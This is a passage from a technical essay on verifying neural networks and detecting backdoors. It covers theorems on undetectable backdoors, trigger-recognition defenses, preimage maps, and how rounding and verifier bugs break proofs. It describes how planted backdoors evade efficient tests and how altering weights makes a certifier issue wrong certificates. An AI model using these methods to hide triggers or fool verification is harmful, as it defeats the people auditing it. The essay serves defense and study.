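Most cryptographers accept the assumption about signatures, which is much weaker than the assumptions behind the white-box results. But only the white-box theorem directly limits set inversion, which uses the weights and so may still detect a backdoor that can't be detected from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

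Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one by any efficient test, even though every input has a small alteration that changes the backdoored classifier's answer. A sound method can never prove the backdoored classifier robust, because it isn't. If an efficient sound method could prove the other classifier robust, its results would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. So for these networks, any efficient sound method must almost always fail to prove robustness, even when the supplier has not planted a backdoor.

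The theorem doesn't rule out methods that take exponential time, so someone could still invert a small enough network exactly. It also assumes that the supplier controls the random choices made in training. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has much less control, and the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor planted this way would be undetectable.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result to deeper networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that the supplier delivers an obfuscated network, and they rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. This is a strong assumption, and current obfuscation methods are far too slow for ordinary use. A customer could also refuse to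 accept an obfuscated network.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender may only need to recognize the trigger when someone uses it, not find it in advance. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of defense.

Backdoor detection can be framed as a game in which an attacker takes a function and changes its output on a randomly chosen trigger, while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives a function, which may or may not have a backdoor, and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A class of functions is defendable if some defender nearly always gets this right.

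The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class from labeled examples. The defender can run the suspect function on random inputs, train a fresh copy on the results, and compare the two on the input being checked. The random inputs almost certainly didn't include the trigger or any other input whose output the attacker changed, so the copy should give the normal answer. If the suspect function gives a different answer, the input is probably the trigger. Christiano and colleagues make this argument precise and prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

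With unlimited computation, a defender's success depends essentially on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can succeed if the attacker changes a share of inputs much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of all reasonably small circuits isn't efficiently defendable. This means that a defender with limited computation can't reliably recognize a trigger, even when given both the trigger and the complete circuit. Small decision trees, by contrast, are easier to defend than to learn. Trained networks probably fall somewhere between these two cases, but nobody has proved where.

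Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) respond to the undetectability results in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by proving that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. To get the answer for one input, the customer runs the model on several random-looking inputs and combines the results, so the model never receives the trigger itself. This works if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, for example if they are close to a linear or low-degree polynomial function of the input. I doubt that labels such as "stop sign" follow such a simple pattern, so the method doesn't yet protect an ordinary image classifier.

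### What makes the problem tractable again

The most reliable remedy is to let fewer inputs vary. The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools solved every problem about these networks, and the problems covered the whole domain. Three tools solved all 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, again over the whole state space.

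Small patches help for a similar reason. The traffic-sign network's first layer turns a photo 32 pixels wide into 30 positions, so each filter is three pixels wide. A 3-by-3 patch can therefore affect only 5 · 5 filter positions, or at most 800 of the layer's 28,800 units. The other units receive constant inputs, so they can't be unstable. A 6-by-6 patch can affect up to 2,048. The effect spreads in later layers, but the analysis starts from a much smaller problem than if the whole photo could change.

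Another remedy is to train the network to be easy to verify. Developers can include the computed bounds in the training objective, which rewards tight bounds. For CIFAR-10 photos in which each pixel may change by up to 2/255, one such classifier labels 83.5% of test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it keeps the correct label under every allowed change for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a second classifier labels only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved this robustness for 35.5%.

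Verifying even these networks can take more computing time than is available. A wider version of the first classifier was more accurate, at 85.4%, but it was proven robust on a smaller share of the photos, 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per photo, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the photos, compared with 6.6% for the narrower version. The wider network may still be the more robust of the two, since the true share could be as high as 74.6%.

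Training for verifiability could also help against deliberate hiding, because a customer can demand a network for which a sound tool proves the required property, rather than search for a backdoor in whatever network arrives. A supplier can't meet this demand with a network whose backdoor violates the property. But honest suppliers have to meet it too, and for now that makes their networks less accurate.

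Another option is to accept some statistical error. When exact bounds take too long, NNV and n2v can estimate output ranges from samples, with a stated probability of being right. SobolBox runs a network on well-spread inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, although it may have missed one. This worked for all 60 problems about an aircraft-taxiing network with four inputs. On the image generators, it got 19 answers right and 2 wrong, and the penalties for the wrong answers reduced its score to zero. Sampling is even less reliable for triggers as rare as the nine-pixel one from the section on counting and sampling.

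AI may also help people develop better tools faster. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a verifier called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and it made no mistakes. Vibecheck combines known techniques with a fast splitting algorithm that may be new, so the hardness theorems still apply to it, but this approach makes it easier to write a verifier for a particular kind of network.

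Users will need a way to check what such tools produce. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track. When a tool reports that no counterexample exists, the organizers eventually want to require a proof that another program can check.

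## What does an incomplete map still guarantee?

An incomplete map gives the same guarantees as a complete one for the regions it has settled, but none for the undecided region, where an attacker can choose a trigger. High coverage is therefore a weak defense by itself, though a partial map can be very useful for deciding which inputs need a closer look.

### What each result proves

| Result | What it proves | What remains open |
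|---|---|---|
| Inner region with at least one input in it | The behavior exists, and every input in the region shows it | Whether other inputs show it too |
| Empty inner region | Nothing | Everything |
| Outer region | No input outside it shows the behavior | Whether any input inside it does |
| Empty outer region | No input in the domain shows the behavior | What happens outside the domain |
| Statistical box | With a stated confidence, nearly all of the box shows the behavior | Where the exceptions are |

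The first row requires an actual input because PREMAP describes an inner region by a list of inequalities, which may have no solution. To establish that a behavior exists, an analyst should pick a point that satisfies the inequalities and run the network on it. This single run may also expose an error in the software.

The outer region can be large even when the behavior is rare or never occurs. The output of the tent network from the earlier sections never exceeds 1, so no input gives an output of at least 1.05. But interval arithmetic on the whole unit square gives a range of −2 to 2, so after one pass the outer region for "at least 1.05" is the entire square.

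The undecided region usually shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. When Björklund and colleagues mapped the effects of a sunbeam on a stop sign, PREMAP2 proved nothing until its bounds were tight enough. Coverage then rose, but the gains got smaller as the pieces shrank. Closing the last gaps may take far more time than the rest.

### Why 95% coverage doesn't stop an attacker

In the nine-pixel patch example from the section on counting and sampling, the trigger fills one billionth of the domain. An analyst could prove that 95% of all patches are harmless while the trigger lies in the undecided 5%.

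A random patch has a one in a billion chance of activating the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the trigger succeeds every time. The 95% figure makes no difference to this attacker, because it measures the share of patches that are harmless and the attacker needs only one harmful patch.

Even at 99.9999% coverage, the undecided region would fill one millionth of the domain, a thousand times the size of the trigger, so the trigger could still fit inside it. Volume alone could rule out this trigger only if the undecided region were smaller than the trigger, and the analyst doesn't know how small the trigger is. The analyst has to prove that the place where it lies is harmless.

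Coverage is more informative about accidents than about attacks. If a controller's inputs were uniformly random, proving 95% of the domain safe would mean that at most 5% of inputs were unsafe. But real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed, and an attacker doesn't follow any distribution the analyst might choose.

### Exact regions, estimated volumes

PREMAP proves that its regions are correct but only estimates their volumes. In Björklund and colleagues' fairness test, PREMAP2 split both hidden units of a second, smaller network with three input variables, so its inner and outer approximations were identical and its map was exact. But its estimate of how often the network predicts a high income for women still varied by about 2.6 percentage points between runs, with an average of 58.4%. ProbSpec, which doesn't sample, bounded the same figure between 56.4% and 57.4%. PREMAP2's average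 was outside that range because only a few of its random points carried much weight under the assumed distribution of people.

Björklund and colleagues use bootstrap intervals to show this kind of uncertainty, but these intervals fail for rare triggers. Suppose we draw 2,000 random points and none activates the backdoor. Bootstrapping resamples those same points, so every resample gives an estimated volume of zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero.

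The sampling rule from the section on counting still gives a valid bound. If 2,000 samples all fail to trigger the behavior, we can be 99.9% confident that the triggering inputs fill less than 0.345% of the domain. That bound allows for more than three million triggers like the nine-pixel one.

Zhang and colleagues also consider *quantitative properties*, such as "the network assigns at least 90% of the first quadrant to lot 1". To prove one, a tool has to calculate the volume of its inner regions instead of estimating it. This is easy for boxes, where we multiply the side lengths, but exact volumes of polytopes become impractical to compute in high dimensions.

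### When rounding breaks a proof

A proof about a theoretical network may not hold for the deployed version. *No Soundness in the Real World* found that none of the verifiers it tested was sound for deployed networks.

How much this matters depends on who chose the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a program that certifies that no small change to an image alters its label, by bounding how fast the network's scores can change. The program computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any wrong certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

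For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found wrong certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the sizes researchers normally test found none.

He then altered the weights so that a very large number enters the calculation and cancels out before the final scores. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found that at least 24 of those certificates were wrong. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates were wrong, or 7.9% of those issued.

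Rounding is therefore a much bigger concern when a supplier may have planted a backdoor than when the network comes from a trusted source. Murray's method calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region, and certifies an image only if its margin is large enough that rounding could not change the classification. The new method rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It certified somewhat fewer images, but the drop was small for every model except the CIFAR-10 one.

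The same remedy could work for preimage maps. Suppose rounding can change the tent network's output by at most 0.001. For the behavior g ≥ 0.9, we would include an input in the inner region only if its exact output is at least 0.901, and exclude an input from the outer region only if its exact output is below 0.899. Two thin bands along the edges of the strip would then stay undecided, however finely we split the input space.

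In earlier years, the organizers of the verification competition also accepted borderline counterexamples, which missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could change the problem, so that one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it exactly meets the conditions when the organizers run the network.

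### Bugs in verifiers

A method can be sound on paper while its implementation has bugs. Such bugs are hard to detect by testing, because when one tool reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, there may be no way to tell whether the proof is right.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) got around this with the planted counterexamples from the last section. Its original set has 206 of them in 26 small networks, and strong attacks found none of them, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Any tool that declared a problem with a planted counterexample safe was wrong.

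Three well-known verifiers did so: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in the first two came from a shared software package, auto_LiRPA, which computes linear bounds. Average-pooling layers average the values in a small window, then move the window along. The package's code treated every move as being as long as the window, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning when the lengths differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, though its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver.

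PREMAP2 uses the same kind of bounds and the same family of tools, so a bug like this could put inputs in an inner region where they don't belong, without making the map look unusual.

Verifiers still made such errors in the main track of the 2026 competition, where nnenum gave 58 wrong or unsupported answers and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Using two tools that share no code for computing bounds would catch some mistakes, but both could still give the same wrong answer.

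### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable approach is to have the verifier output a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are large programs built for speed, and that proving an entire verifier correct is usually infeasible. With a separate checker, only the checker has to be correct.

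A proof that no input shows a behavior can take the form of a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes one in which each branching point is a case split and each leaf contains a proof that its case is impossible. The tent network gives a small example. To prove that its output never reaches 1.05, we split the inputs at s = 1:

- If s ≤ 1, the output is s, so we would need s ≥ 1.05. Adding 1 − s ≥ 0 and s − 1.05 ≥ 0 gives −0.05 ≥ 0, which is false.
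- If s ≥ 1, the output is 2 − s, so we would need s ≤ 0.95. Adding s − 1 ≥ 0 and 0.95 − s ≥ 0 again gives −0.05 ≥ 0.

A leaf of a larger proof stores a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker based on this idea, with a formally verified core. The checker can check the multipliers without information about how the verifier found them.

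A proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and storing one may take a lot of memory even for a small network, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Checkers also have limits. Marabou's built-in checker uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it may make rounding errors too. *PICID* (2025) produces proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read, and over 99% of its proofs passed. But according to the paper, only one checker for neural network proofs had been formally verified, and it could handle only small networks.

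*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the proof assistant Lean to recompute the bounds. Lean confirmed robustness in 6 of 30 problems for digit classifiers, while an unchecked tool reported it in 13. Even those 6 results depend on ordinary computer arithmetic, which is assumed to be correct without proof. Lean can use a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic instead, but this is extremely slow. One stage of an experiment with a controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 20 minutes with the precise model.

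AI may reduce the work of building checkers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote formally verified checkers for general-purpose logic solvers, including one that handles floating-point numbers. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries in one test. When the researchers planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools let some through in six places, which the researchers then fixed. The project did not apply the checkers to neural networks.

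A preimage map is close to a checkable proof. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes one type of certificate as a finite set of pieces that cover a region, with a bound on the network's score for each piece. A map consists of such pieces. A checker would have to recompute the bounds and confirm that the pieces cover the domain, but it could skip the search for good places to split the domain.

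Statistical boxes are harder to certify formally. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that a checker for probabilistic guarantees would need a formal version of the probability theory behind them. An auditor who doubts a statistical box can instead draw new random points from it and run the network on them.

### What every guarantee depends on

Even a perfectly checked proof holds only for the network's exact weights and for the domain, trigger family and target output set that the analyst chose. Fine-tuning a network or storing its weights with fewer digits produces a different network, and the old map may be wrong for it.

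The same caution applies to every step between the weights and the answer. Verifiers usually analyze an exported copy of a model, and George and colleagues warn that exporting can change details such as how the network pads the edges of an image. The proof then applies to the copy but not to the model in use. An operator can catch an accidental swap of the model file by recording the file's digital fingerprint and checking it before relying on the map, but this doesn't detect a faulty export.

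### Using a partial map

At run time, an operator can let through inputs from regions proven harmless and refuse or check the rest. In the nine-pixel example, this would hold back 5% of random patches, along with every patch that contains the trigger. An attacker can choose an input in the undecided region, but the operator will still refuse or check it. The 95% coverage is therefore useful as a filter, even though it was nearly worthless as a guarantee.

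The filter is worthwhile only when the check takes longer than looking up the input in the map. If the behavior is a simple condition on the output, running the network once shows whether an input triggers it, so no map is needed. The check also has to recognize the misbehavior. A map of patches on one photo doesn't apply to another, so filtering suits controllers with a few inputs better than image classifiers.

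Corsi and colleagues used a map in this way to decide when to run their safety shield. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) does the same for one module of a robot's controller. It calls the regions where the shield stays off "provably safe", but it finds them with ε-ProVe, which relies on sampling. Some of these regions may therefore contain unsafe inputs unless they are also checked with a complete verifier, as Corsi and colleagues did in their first task.

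Testers can also sample only from the undecided region. The nine-pixel trigger fills one part in 50 million of the undecided 5%, so about 345 million random patches from that region give a 99.9% chance of finding it. Sampling from the whole domain would take about 7 billion patches, 20 times as many, for the same chance. This reduction doesn't make very rare triggers easy to find, so an analyst may do better by giving the remaining pieces to a complete verifier.

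Partial maps can show which parts of an image to test first. Björklund and colleagues made pictures that combined one traffic sign with three unrelated photos, and trained a classifier to recognize the sign. They then estimated, for each position, how many of the possible 4-by-4 patches would change the classifier's answer. Every position that stood out was in the quadrant with the sign. For about a fifth of the pictures, they found no patch that changed the answer, but the time PREMAP2 needed at each position was still a useful hint about which areas mattered.

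Finally, a developer can compare two versions of a model. If the behavior fills at most 2% of the domain in the old version and at least 3% in the new one, the update has made the behavior more common. This conclusion is only as certain as the volumes. A new trigger the size of the nine-pixel one would not visibly change them.

Comparing the regions avoids both problems. In the section on policy violations, a small change to one weight of the tent network extended the strip from s = 1.1 to about 1.111. The box [0.551, 0.555]² lies inside the new preimage and outside the old one, which proves that the update added triggering inputs, however small the box is. To prove that an update added none, the developer can show that the new version's outer region fits inside the old version's inner region. This works only if the update shrank the preimage enough to clear the undecided regions of both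 maps.
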